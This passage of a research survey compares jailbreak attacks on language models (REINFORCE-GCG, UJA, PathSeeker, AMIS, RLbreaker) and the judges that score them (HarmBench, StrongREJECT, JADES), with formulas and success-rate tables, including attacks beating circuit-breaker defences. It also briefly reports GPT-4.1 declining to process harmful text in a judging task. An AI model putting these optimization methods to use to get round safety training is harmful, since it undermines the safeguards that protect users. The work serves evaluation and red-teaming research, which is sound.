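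Another difficulty with rubrics is that they can contain an answer without containing a model response. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train models to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. In one version of the task, the target model has to output an exact string, which is clearly a reference answer. In another, the goal is a question about the response and the answer that the response should support. One example asks why veins appear blue and specifies a false explanation, that the blood is deoxygenated. A separate model then estimates how strongly the response supports that explanation.

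Many different texts could satisfy a rubric, and none of them is a model to copy. But the rubric's author still decided in advance what the response must assert. If a rubric for a harmful request listed the correct technical steps, its author would have had to know the answer, and the rubric would amount to a reference answer in note form.

It is reasonable not to count general grading rules as a reference answer, because anyone could write them without knowing how to answer a single request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) prints the instructions for HarmBench's classifier, which receives the request, the response and a fixed set of such rules. One rule is that very short or vague content does not count.

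HarmBench also includes a judge that does need a reference answer. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, Mazeika and colleagues use hashes, short fingerprints computed from text, to check whether the response contains the protected passage. The judge takes only the request and the response as input, but it already stores hashes of the protected text.

Some judges are trained on labelled examples. To build HarmBench's main classifier, Mazeika and colleagues generated responses to every request in the benchmark and had GPT-4 label them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the cases where its label differed from GPT-4's. An attack that uses this classifier is reference-free, because nobody has to supply an answer during the search. But in Geisler and colleagues' main experiments, REINFORCE uses the classifier on HarmBench requests, so the classifier may already have been trained on answers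 to the same requests it is scoring.

### Where the knowledge of the answer goes

Lin and colleagues liken proxy-based attacks to supervised learning and their own PathSeeker to unsupervised learning, because only the proxy-based attacks need an answer to the harmful question. The comparison is accurate for the individual question, but half of PathSeeker's reward comes from GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge. Lin and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts on attack success by hand and agreed with all of them. They credited this to the effort that commercial developers put into teaching models to identify harmful content, which means that much of the supervision took place before the attack began.

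Ito and colleagues describe a direct way to build the influence of reference answers into a judge. Researchers score many outputs with a metric that uses references, train a model to predict those scores, and then use the model without any references. The references still influence every score through the model's training.

Deutsch and colleagues make a more general argument. Any function that scores an output for a given input also determines which output would score highest:

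$$y^{*}(b) = \arg\max_{y} h(b, y).$$

Every judge contains a reference answer for every request, in the sense that some response would score highest, even if finding it would take an impossibly long search. Researchers have concluded that scoring texts with a reference-free metric amounts to using one text-generating model, with its own mistakes, to evaluate another. When they searched for the highest-scoring translations under one such metric, they found a German sentence about a man with a hangover translated as one about a man with a powerful cat. The German word can mean either, but the metric gave this translation a better score than the correct human one.

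Jailbreak attacks are more constrained than that search because an attacker chooses only the prompt, whereas Deutsch and colleagues could choose the output directly. UJA's first stage comes closest to their procedure, since it edits the response itself to satisfy the judge.

An attack that uses a judge instead of a reference answer only needs the judge to recognise a harmful answer, which is often easier than writing one. The judge can accept answers that nobody thought of in advance, and it can score a new request without anyone preparing a text for it. But it has nothing to check the details against, so it may accept a response that is specific, confident and on topic even though the instructions would never work.

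*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives some idea of how much the lack of a reference answer affects judging, although its tasks are ordinary ones rather than harmful requests. Across 11 open models acting as judges, the average agreement between two judges was 76.6% without a reference answer and 81.4% with one. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because judges that share a reference can also share its errors. The gain was smallest, at two percentage points, on examples built to mislead judges, which are the closest of the five test sets to what an attack produces.

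## Whether dropping the reference answer finds more failures

If an affirmative opening is a poor objective, an attack should succeed more often when it stops aiming for one and changes nothing else. The experiments that come closest to testing this use white-box access. Geisler and colleagues gave GCG a new loss and changed little else in its search. Huang and colleagues compared their attack, UJA, with several attacks that aim for a fixed opening.

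### The REINFORCE attack

REINFORCE is an old method from reinforcement learning for raising an average reward by sampling. Geisler and colleagues apply it to the prompt. At each step their attack collects up to four responses:

- the seed, which is the usual affirmative opening, continued by the target model;
- one random sample;
- the greedy response, which the model writes by always taking the most likely next token;
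- the most likely harmful response that the search has seen so far, if there is one.

HarmBench's classifier then scores each response between 0 and 1. The seed's opening gets at least 0.5, whatever the classifier makes of it. Next, the attack compares each score with the others. With K responses scoring h₁ to h_K, response i gets the weight

$$w_i = h_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big(0.1 + \sum_{j \neq i} h_j\Big),$$

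which is its own score minus the average of the others, with an imaginary extra response of score 0.1 included in that average. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log p(y_i \mid P).$$

Lowering the loss makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The attack then runs like GCG, but with this loss instead of the usual one.

A simplified example shows how the direction of the search changes. Suppose the seed scores 0.5 and the random and greedy responses are refusals that score 0. The weights are 0.47, −0.20 and −0.20, so the attack pushes towards the seed and away from the refusals. If the random sample later scores 0.9, the weights become 0.17 for the seed, 0.70 for the random sample and −0.50 for the greedy refusal, so the attack now pushes mostly towards a response the model wrote itself. If all the responses score 0, the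 extra 0.1 makes the attack move away from all of them.

Geisler and colleagues ran this attack on 200 HarmBench requests. They also used the new loss in PGD (projected gradient descent), which treats each token of the prompt as an adjustable mixture of tokens and rounds the result to real text. The table shows the success rates with each loss.

| Target model | GCG, opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
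|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new loss does better in all ten comparisons, but the doubling on Llama 3 occurs only with GCG. PGD already reached 57% on that model with the ordinary opening. With 200 requests, PGD's gain on Llama 2 is small enough to be chance.

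Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Geisler and colleagues report that the attack success rate against Llama 3 with this defence rose from 2% to 50%, but the two figures come from different tests. REINFORCE reached 23% with the ordinary opening as its seed. To reach 50%, they used harmful answers they had already obtained from the undefended Llama 3, and counted only the requests for which they had such an answer.

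A fairer comparison gives both attacks the same openings, which AdvPrefix selects for the model. REINFORCE still succeeded more often, on 48% of requests with these openings as seeds, compared with 14% for GCG with them as fixed targets. Some of the successes may be of little use to an attacker, because the defended model often began to stutter late in its responses.

### Where the gain comes from

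On the undefended Llama 3, a better opening helps almost as much as a new objective. AdvPrefix's openings raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 70%, the REINFORCE loss raised it to 73%, and using both raised it to 81%. Yang and colleagues also kept a target text throughout and still got their large gain on this model.

Geisler and colleagues also added the ingredients of their attack one at a time on Llama 3:

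| Responses in the loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Opening only (ordinary GCG) | 35% |
| + random sample | 36% |
| + continuation of the opening | 34% |
| + remembered harmful response | 56% |
| + greedy response | 73% |

Sampling and scoring a response did not raise the success rate by itself. The rate rose only when the attack could return to a harmful response the model had already given, and rose again when the attack also took the model's most likely response into account. The earlier response works much like a reference answer, except that it comes from the target model. Every row of the table includes the seed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work without any outside text.

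Xiu and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these results. Their attack picks a new target from the model's own responses each round. In one run they traced, the harmful target used in round eight was out of reach in round one. The early targets were close to refusals, and the attack succeeded within a round or two of sampling one that was harmful enough. Success seems to depend on whether the attack aims for something the model is already close to writing. An attack can do that by dropping the fixed opening or by choosing a better one.

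Three other differences complicate the comparison between GCG and REINFORCE. The first is that once the greedy response is harmful, REINFORCE rejects any token change that would make it harmless again, and it returns the best prompt it found instead of the last one. The final test scores the greedy response with the same classifier, so REINFORCE can select prompts using the same measure as the test. Ordinary GCG can't, which may account for part of the gain.

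The second difference is the judge. In the PGD experiments, Geisler and colleagues used a smaller classifier for the search than for the final test, which gives an idea of the judge's effect. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the search classifier rated 96% of the attacks as successful and the test classifier 70%, both based on 128 tokens. On Llama 3 the figures were 60% and 48%, and PGD with an ordinary opening did better than REINFORCE on the same test, at 55%. With 512-token responses, REINFORCE was ahead again, 69% to 57%. So the attacks were partly fitted to the judge used in the search, but most of REINFORCE's advantage remained under a different judge once the responses were long enough.

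Finally, REINFORCE uses more computation. A step took 1.3 seconds with ordinary GCG and between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds with REINFORCE, depending on how long and how harmful the responses were. In the first table, both attacks run for 500 steps, which favours REINFORCE. But extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because when Geisler and colleagues let ordinary GCG run for 5,000 steps on Llama 3, REINFORCE still had the higher success rate at most running times.

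### UJA's two stages

The judge that guides UJA's search is GPTFuzzer's classifier, a small model that reads only the response.

The first stage starts from the target model's current response, usually a refusal, and doesn't use the prompt. It treats the response as a set of adjustable numbers and follows the judge's gradient until the judge labels the text unsafe. If the original is a refusal, the penalty for straying from its meaning opposes this change, so the result is a compromise between unsafe text and the original refusal.

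In the second stage, UJA searches for a prompt that yields the edited response. The judge and the target model split text into tokens differently, so UJA translates the edit into the target model's vocabulary. For example, "crazy" is one token for the judge and two for Llama 3. UJA then adds the translated edit to the target model's output scores and adjusts the prompt to reduce the squared difference between the model's actual output scores and this fixed sum. It then gets a new response and begins again. The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the judge scores a response above 0.9.

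In the March 2026 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 85.5% on Llama 3 8B after at most 100 rounds, with 100 requests from AdvBench. This is 31.5 points above the best white-box rival in their results, AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write suffixes and reached 54%. They report a lead of 37.5 points because they name COLD-Attack as the best white-box rival, although they list AdvPrompter as a white-box attack too. COLD-Attack adjusts all the tokens of a suffix together to elicit a fixed opening.

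The 85.5% is the mean of two judges' results, 85% from the judge that guided the search and 86% from HarmBench's classifier, which was not used in the search. Their agreement suggests that UJA wasn't merely exploiting its own judge's errors. When Huang and colleagues replaced the search judge with three other safety classifiers, the rate according to HarmBench's classifier stayed between 89% and 93%.

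The size of the lead is much less stable. The table shows success rates on Llama 3 according to five judges. It includes PAIR, which also needs no reference answer, for comparison.

| Judge | UJA | COLD-Attack | AdvPrompter | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (UJA's search judge) | 85% | 52% | 50% | 59% |
| HarmBench classifier | 86% | 44% | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 86% | 66% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 58% | 52% | 43% |
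| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 42% | 58% | 64% |

UJA comes first in every row, but its lead over COLD-Attack ranges from 3 to 42 points. With only 100 requests, a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on which requests are used. On 100 requests from HarmBench, UJA scored 61% against Llama 3 and PAIR scored 38%, according to the search judge. Under HarmBench's classifier, PAIR scored 75%, UJA 72% and AdvPrompter 69%, effectively a tie. On Mistral 7B, COLD-Attack (69%) and GCG (63%) both scored higher than UJA (57%) under the same classifier.

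The limit of 100 rounds raises another doubt, because Huang and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps with a batch size of 16, whereas its usual configuration has 500 steps and 512 candidates at each. UJA still took less time, at 6.9 hours against 42.8 for GCG. COLD-Attack is the most informative comparison, because UJA borrows its method of turning adjustable numbers back into text. With 300 steps instead of 100, COLD-Attack took 8.1 hours and reached 52.5%, so UJA's lead on AdvBench holds at roughly equal running time.

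The two papers' disagreement about AdvPrefix is harder to explain. On Llama 3, with HarmBench requests and HarmBench's classifier, Geisler and colleagues measured 70% for GCG with AdvPrefix's openings, while Huang and colleagues measured 20%. Their figures for ordinary GCG are close, at 35% and 40%, so a tight budget probably doesn't explain the difference. This 50-point gap is larger than most of the gains attributed to either paper's objective, so comparisons within one set-up are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

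### More successes or different ones

A higher success rate doesn't show whether an attack finds kinds of failure that other attacks miss, although finding such failures is part of the appeal of dropping the reference answer.

Huang and colleagues plotted the harmful responses from UJA and four rival attacks on a map that places responses with similar meanings close together. UJA's points were more spread out, while those of GCG and COLD-Attack formed tight clusters, as one would expect if a fixed opening leads to similar answers. But UJA produced more harmful responses, so some of the spread may reflect the larger number of points. Geisler and colleagues give examples rather than a measurement. In some of their successful attacks, the model refused in its first sentences and then answered anyway. An attack that aims for a compliant first phrase is not designed to find such responses.

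All the models in these main experiments are open and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues also tried their Llama 3 8B prompts on the 70-billion-parameter version, with one query per request. UJA's prompts succeeded on 35% of AdvBench requests and COLD-Attack's on 26%, as scored by UJA's search judge. Both sets of results are weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026, which are far more capable and often sit behind filters.

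### What carries over to black-box attacks

Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided token changes with random ones and used the REINFORCE loss to choose among them. The attack still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so the benefit came largely from how it chose between prompts. This is encouraging for attackers without access to gradients.

That choice still depends on token probabilities. At every step, REINFORCE calculates how likely the target model is to give the stored responses after each of 512 candidate prompts, without generating any new text. An attacker who sees only text would have to query the target model with each candidate and judge the reply. HarmBench's classifier would not rank those replies finely, because it nearly always returns a score close to 0 or 1. The white-box attack can rank candidates more finely because it uses the target model's own probabilities.

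The white-box experiments also test a different kind of reference answer. REINFORCE and UJA improve on attacks that use a short opening as the reference, whereas RL-JACK and RLbreaker use a proxy's full answer, which has different weaknesses. The white-box results therefore don't show how much an attack would gain by dropping the proxy's answer.

Existing comparisons between whole black-box attacks contradict each other. Huang and colleagues tested RLbreaker, PAIR and ECLIPSE, an attack in which a language model proposes suffixes and learns from a judge's scores. On Llama 3 with AdvBench requests, the success rates measured with HarmBench's classifier were 28% for RLbreaker, 53% for ECLIPSE and 66% for PAIR. In the RLbreaker paper, Chen and colleagues found that RLbreaker outperformed PAIR, by 53% to 1% on Llama 2 70B and by 37% to 9% on GPT-3.5.

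Neither ranking shows how useful a proxy answer is, because the papers used different models, budgets and judges. Huang and colleagues allowed RLbreaker at most 100 queries, while Chen and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 for training and testing combined. The later paper also describes RLbreaker's reward as a harmfulness score, which differs from the original reward, so it is unclear which one the experiment used.

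Experiments that change only the reward are more useful. Chen and colleagues had already tried refusal phrases as a reward in RL-JACK, and they repeated the swap with RLbreaker on Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. This time they used GPT-4 as the final judge, and the refusal check again did worse than similarity to the proxy. This is better evidence because neither version of the agent had trained on the measure used to grade it. However, neither experiment used a judge's score as the reward, so they leave out the comparison that matters here.

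*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* compares three rewards for training an attack, including a judge's score. On Qwen3-8B, with the learning method and the set of possible rewrites held constant, the success rate was 96% with the paper's own reward, 88% with a GPT-4 judge's score from 0 to 10, and 82% with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Choosing rewrites at random, without learning, reached 64%. A judge's score can therefore train such an attack, and a graded score helps somewhat more than a success-or-failure one. But none of these rewards measures similarity to a reference answer.

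No published study, including the PathSeeker paper, appears to have compared rewards based on a proxy's answer with rewards based on a judge's score in otherwise identical black-box attacks. In a simple experiment, researchers could train RLbreaker's agent once with each reward, using the same rewrites, training requests and query budget, and then grade both versions with a judge not used to train either. They would also need to count the cost of calling the judge at every training step, since Chen and colleagues used a proxy to avoid that cost.

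## How a response is scored without a known answer

Without a reference answer, a black-box attack needs another way to identify which failed attempts came closest to success. A yes-or-no verdict is little help. If 99 out of 100 attempts fail, the verdict carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if success and failure were equally likely. A score with more levels can carry more information, as long as differences in the score reflect real progress.

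| Type of score | What it reads | What it returns | Ranks failed attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase check | Response | Refused or not | No |
| Classifier | Response, often with the request | Harmful or not, sometimes with a probability | Only through the probability |
| Graded judge | Request and response | A number, such as 1 to 10 | Yes |
| Rubric | Request and response | A refusal verdict and quality ratings, combined into one number | Yes, except among refusals |
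| Sub-questions | Request and response | A weighted sum of partial scores | Yes, by how much they answer |
| Diagnostic judge | Request and response | A score, with separate ratings or written advice | Yes, and it indicates what to fix |

### Refusal phrases

The simplest method is to count any response without a refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this check and eight other scoring methods with human judgement, using 17 jailbreak methods, 60 requests and four models. The researchers included one model that had lost its safety training so that some answers would be really harmful. Five people rated the 1,361 responses, and the researchers rescaled the median ratings to run from 0 to 1.

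The refusal-phrase check overstated harm by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the opposite order to the human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse).

Souly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. An earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the responses were not refusals, but most were vacuous or incoherent.

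Phrase matching can also miss successful attacks. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) scores the same attacks with phrase matching and with a judge. On Qwen3, the paper's own attack succeeded on 39% of requests according to phrase matching and 73% according to the judge, probably because a response can contain a refusal phrase and still go on to answer. On Vicuna, the scoring method changes which attack ranks higher. With phrase matching, nanoGCG, a version of GCG, scores 81% and the paper's attack scores 71%. With the judge, the paper's attack scores 79%, and nanoGCG scores no more than 38% on any model.

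### Classifiers and graded judges

Some classifiers read only the response and look for harmful content. OpenAI's moderation filter works this way, and it missed most of the harm in Souly and colleagues' test. On responses that people had rated above zero, its score was off by 0.76 on average. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) explains that such classifiers can fail because a harmful answer can be written in neutral language, and an abusive response may not answer the question at all.

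HarmBench's classifier, which also reads the request, did far better. It overstated harm by only 0.01 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated with the human ranking at 0.82. But its scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it is better suited to grading finished attacks than to guiding a search.

A graded judge is a language model that receives the request, the response and scoring instructions, and returns a number. It can score a general discussion higher than a flat refusal, and a partial answer higher than both. In *Metis* (2026), for example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak, so a response that scores 9 is a failure, but the search can use the score to identify it as close to a success.

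Using a scale with more levels does not make a judge more accurate. Two graded judges in Souly and colleagues' test overstated harm by 0.15 and 0.21, and their scores had rank correlations of only 0.25 and 0.16 with people's scores. One of them scored how far the response violated ethical, legal or safety guidelines, which an offensive response can do without helping the attacker.

### A rubric for usefulness

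Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure how much a response helps someone who wants the request fulfilled. A language model reads the request and the response, reasons about them in writing, and then gives three scores. The first is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5, and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

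Suppose a response doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 2 for being convincing. These become 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.5. If the same response counted as a refusal, the score would be 0.

The formula gives all refusals the same score, so a search can't use it to distinguish a firm refusal from one where the model is close to complying. It also averages the two ratings, so a very convincing response with nothing specific in it still gets 0.5.

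Compared with human ratings, StrongREJECT overstated harm by 0.01, about the same as HarmBench's classifier. Its average error was slightly smaller, at 0.08 compared with 0.09, and its rank correlation was slightly higher, at 0.85. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to imitate the rubric's scores, and it reached a rank correlation of 0.90. They had chosen requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, which makes the responses easier to rate than responses to requests that need expert knowledge.

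### Scores built from sub-questions

A single overall judgement can hide which parts of the request a response has answered. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, borrow a method from marking exams. A language model first splits the request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A second step removes sentences of the response that have nothing to do with the request. A third matches the remaining sentences to the sub-questions. A judge then scores each answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the total is

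$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i.$$

One example is a request for bomb-making instructions. The response listed baking ingredients, described assembly vaguely and did not mention detonation.

| Sub-question | Weight | Matching sentences | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly | 0.45 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1125 |
| Detonation | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 0.1125 is below the 0.25 threshold, so the attack failed. A total of at least 0.75 counts as a full success, and a total between the two thresholds counts as a partial success. The ten sentences about materials added nothing to the total, although a judge that rewarded length or a tidy list might well have given them credit.

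JADES needs no reference answer because its sub-questions specify what an answer should cover without supplying the content. But the sub-questions are sometimes flawed. Two annotators examined 100 sets and rejected two. One rejected set was for a request to explain a false claim about the 2020 US presidential election. It included a sub-question about whether the response pointed out that the claim was false, so a response would have gained points for doing the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

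Chu and colleagues had three people label 400 responses as failed, partly successful or successful. When partial successes counted as successes, JADES's labels matched theirs on 98.5% of responses, over nine percentage points more than any other method tested. When the three labels were kept separate, agreement was 86%, mainly because JADES rated 48 of the 117 full successes as partial.

Mu later found a smaller advantage for JADES. Mu ran JADES, StrongREJECT and three other methods with the same language model, a version of Qwen without safety training, and compared them with HarmBench's classifier. On the same 400 responses, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The order was the same on 330 responses from a different research team, with 95.2% for JADES and 93.0% for StrongREJECT, so JADES's lead doesn't depend on its designers'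 own data.

Those agreement rates overstate how well the judges identify successful jailbreaks. The second set contains no refusals and only 73 successes, so a judge that marked every response as a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's yes-or-no judge agreed with people on 85.5% of these responses, but more than a third of the responses it marked as successes were failures.

The choice of language model matters partly because some models refuse to do the judging. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in every step except writing the sub-questions, GPT-4.1 often declined to process the harmful text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.22, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini.

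Stricter scoring lowers the success rates of known attacks. On Llama-2, LAA's success rate fell from 90% with JailbreakBench's judge to 49% with JADES. PAIR's rate on Vicuna fell from 69% to 38%, and only 2% of requests got a full answer. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a similar drop on newer models. Its attack succeeded on at least 97.6% of requests when success depended only on a score threshold, but on 67% to 79% when a checklist also had to confirm that the response contained something the attacker could act on.

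JADES also has an optional fact-checking module, which splits the response into single claims, checks each one and passes the results to the judge. Chu and colleagues tested it on 200 responses to 50 questions whose answers they had taken from Wikipedia. The module raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, to 97%. It partly remedies the main weakness of judging without a reference answer, though it should work best where reliable sources are easy to find.

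JADES was designed to grade finished attacks. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models through Iterative Tool-Disguised Attacks via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses its score to steer a search. The reward for that search also counts the density of information in the response.

### Judges that say what is missing

An attacker can't tell from a total score of 0.4 whether the response was vague or incomplete, and the two problems call for different changes to the prompt. Tan and colleagues therefore have their judge answer four questions about each response. They use an evaluation model called Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

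The first question asks how the response treats the request, with seven possible answers, including refusing, complying, doing both, and answering a harmless version of the question. The others rate relevance, specificity and completeness. The score that steers the search is

$$m = \left[p(\text{complies}) + p(\text{does both})\right] \times S,$$

where S is the specificity rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If Jev gives a 50% probability to complying, 20% to doing both, and a specificity of 2 out of 3, the score is 0.7 × 0.67, or about 0.47. Multiplying is stricter than StrongREJECT's average: a convincing response with no specific content gets 0. The probabilities also allow the score to vary between responses that look like refusals, as long as their specificity is above zero.

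Relevance and completeness don't affect this score, but the attacker model receives them as diagnostic feedback. If an attempt beats the previous best in its line of search and the response engages with the request, the program compares specificity with completeness and prompts the attacker to improve whichever is lower. Otherwise, the program tries a different approach.

With 10 queries per request, the attack succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests across five open models, compared with 59% for PAIR and 73% for TAP, a related tree-search attack. It also beat TAP on the closed models, by 66% to 62% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 78% to 67% on GPT-4.1 mini and 19% to 15% on Claude Haiku 5.5. HarmBench's classifier graded the responses.

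The comparison can't show how much the diagnosis contributes, because Tan and colleagues' attack also differs from its rivals in its judge and search method. With a weaker attacker model, TAP's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 32%, while the success rate of Tan and colleagues' attack fell only from 86% to 78%. This fits the idea that the diagnosis helps, since a weak attacker may benefit most from being told what to improve.

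In Metis, the judge scores each response and also writes suggestions for the next attempt. The quality of those suggestions depends on the judge, which agreed with human experts 77% of the time.

### PathSeeker: rewarding longer and more harmful responses

In PathSeeker (2024), Lin and colleagues tried to replace the proxy model's answer with signals from the target model's own responses. While attacking models by hand, they noticed two changes as responses moved from refusal to compliance. The responses used more and more words, and a judge's score shifted even while the judge still classified them as harmless. They built a reward from both signals.

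In each round, the program picks a harmful question and a template, which is a jailbreak text with a space for the question. Two agents, one for the question and one for the template, each choose one of five ways to rewrite their text, and GPT-4o-mini does the rewriting. The program then sends the combined prompt to the target model.

To score the response, GPT-4o-mini first extracts the parts that could answer the question. The program then counts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in those parts to get the word count W. Lin and colleagues describe W as richness of vocabulary, but their printed procedure counts every occurrence, so repeating a word raises W as much as using a new one.

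GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge and returns a number J from 0 to 200 for how likely the response is to contain illegal or unethical advice. The judge's instructions, as printed, include only the response, so only the extraction step makes the reward depend on the question.

The reward depends on how much each number has changed since the previous attempt:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(\Delta W) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(\Delta J), \qquad g(\Delta) = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + \Delta) & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ -\ln(1 + |\Delta|) & \text{if } \Delta < 0. \end{cases}$$

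Suppose the word count rises from 6 to 30 and the judge's score from 20 to 35. These increases of 24 and 15 give a reward of (ln 25 + ln 16)/2, or about 3.0. If the next response falls back to the old values, the reward is about −3.0. The agents learn which change helped even if both responses fail.

Rewarding the logarithm of each change favors gradual increases. A rise of 24 words in one step earns ln 25, or 3.2, before weighting, while the same rise in four steps of six earns 4 × ln 7, or 7.8. If the count then drops back to its starting point in one step, the agents lose only 3.2 and keep a net reward of 4.6, even though the count is no higher than when they started. Each round also draws a new question at random, so the previous values may belong to a different question, and part of the change may be unrelated to what the agents did.

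### When a longer answer is not a more harmful one

The word count is based on the assumption that a model says more as it relaxes its safety rules. This suits models that refuse in a sentence or two, but it suits others less well, because a refusal can also include a long explanation and safe alternatives. Such responses are common enough that Tan and colleagues give them their own category. The extraction step should remove this text, but it relies on GPT-4o-mini to recognise what would answer the question. The baking ingredients in the JADES example would probably have passed this step, since they were presented as the materials the request asked for.

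Conversely, word count can underrate a short answer, because a few words can completely fulfil a request for a name, a figure or a web address. Chu and colleagues describe responses that surround a short usable answer, such as the names of gambling sites, with long legal and ethical warnings. Only a small part of such a response is harmful, and the word count doesn't measure how serious that part is.

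The judge's half of the reward is meant to correct such errors, but the word count can outweigh it. If a response gains 300 content words while the judge's score falls by 20, the reward is still positive, at (ln 301 − ln 21)/2, or about 1.3. Even a rise from 0 to 200 in the judge's score adds less to the reward than those 300 words do (5.3 compared with 5.7, before weighting).

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) also extracts the relevant parts of a response, but has a judge assess the extracted text instead of counting its words. JADES's cleaning step does much the same. Both keep the useful part of PathSeeker's idea, which is to ignore material that doesn't bear on the request.

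### What the PathSeeker experiments support

Lin and colleagues tested each half of the reward separately on Llama-2-7b. The first column below gives the success rate of the best single template on 100 questions. The second counts a question as answered if any of the best five templates worked. The first row comes from a separate experiment on the same model, in which the program chose rewrites at random.

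| Reward | Best template | Any of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| None (random rewrites) | 74% | 91% |
| Word count alone | 70% | 92% |
| Judge's score alone | 74% | 95% |
| Both | 98% | 98% |

With a single template, the two signals combined do far better than either one alone. The jump to 98% is hard to explain, because neither signal alone trains the agents to do better than choosing at random. The signals may correct each other's errors, as Lin and colleagues intended, or the results may vary a great deal between runs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the language models and agents affects their results. With five templates, most of the difference between the combination and the single signals disappears.

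On GLM-4-air, a commercial model, the pattern was similar but weaker. The best template reached 89% with the word count, 88% with the judge and 100% with both.

The high rate without any learning suggests that the starting material matters. PathSeeker begins with 77 human-written templates that had already worked as jailbreaks. It favours those with the best record and adds successful new versions to the collection. PathSeeker doesn't need a harmful reference answer, but it does depend on these templates, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation.

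GPTFuzzer starts from the same templates and questions as PathSeeker. Its best template succeeded on an average of 94.5% of questions across 12 models, compared with 98.9% for PathSeeker. The clear difference was on a thirteenth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where GPTFuzzer never succeeded and PathSeeker reached 82%, although that figure was much lower under a second judge.

PathSeeker also sent fewer queries to the target model, with 3,000 during the search and 1,500 for the final test, compared with 50,000 for GPTFuzzer. These counts exclude calls to the helper model, GPT-4o-mini, which performs two rewrites, one extraction and one judgement each round, or roughly 12,000 calls over the search. Lin and colleagues report that PathSeeker still took longer to run than the other attacks.

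### AMIS: revising the scoring instructions

PathSeeker uses a reward fixed in advance. *Align to Misalign* (Koo, Kim and Kim, 2025), presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, describes AMIS, a two-loop method that revises its scoring instructions during the attack.

The inner loop works on one request at a time. An attacker model writes five new prompts, the target model responds, and GPT-4o-mini scores the responses from 1 to 10. The five best prompts so far become examples for the next round. After five rounds on every request, the outer loop compares the scores with yes-or-no verdicts on the same responses, which also come from GPT-4o-mini but under different instructions. For a response with score s, the agreement is

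$$\alpha = 100 \left(1 - \frac{|s - s^*|}{9}\right),$$

where s* is 10 if the verdict is yes and 1 if it is no. A failed attempt that scores 5.5 gives an agreement of 50, and a successful one that scores 8 gives 77.8. A language model sees all the earlier scoring instructions with their average agreement and writes a new version intended to do better. The whole process runs five times.

Agreement is perfect only when every failure scores 1 and every success scores 10, which would make the score sparse. A near miss that deserves a 6 lowers the agreement to 44. If the outer loop optimized agreement far enough, it would remove the intermediate scores that make the inner loop's score useful. In practice, the revised instructions stayed well short of that point.

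On 50 AdvBench requests, AMIS succeeded on 88% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% with Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. The best competing methods reached 46% and 38%. A request counted as a success if any prompt from the search worked. Koo and colleagues also compared different scoring instructions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 25 rounds of search for each. The last column gives the average StrongREJECT score of the best response to each request.

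| Score used in the search | Success rate | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 80% | 0.41 |
| StrongREJECT, 0 to 5 | 68% | 0.17 |
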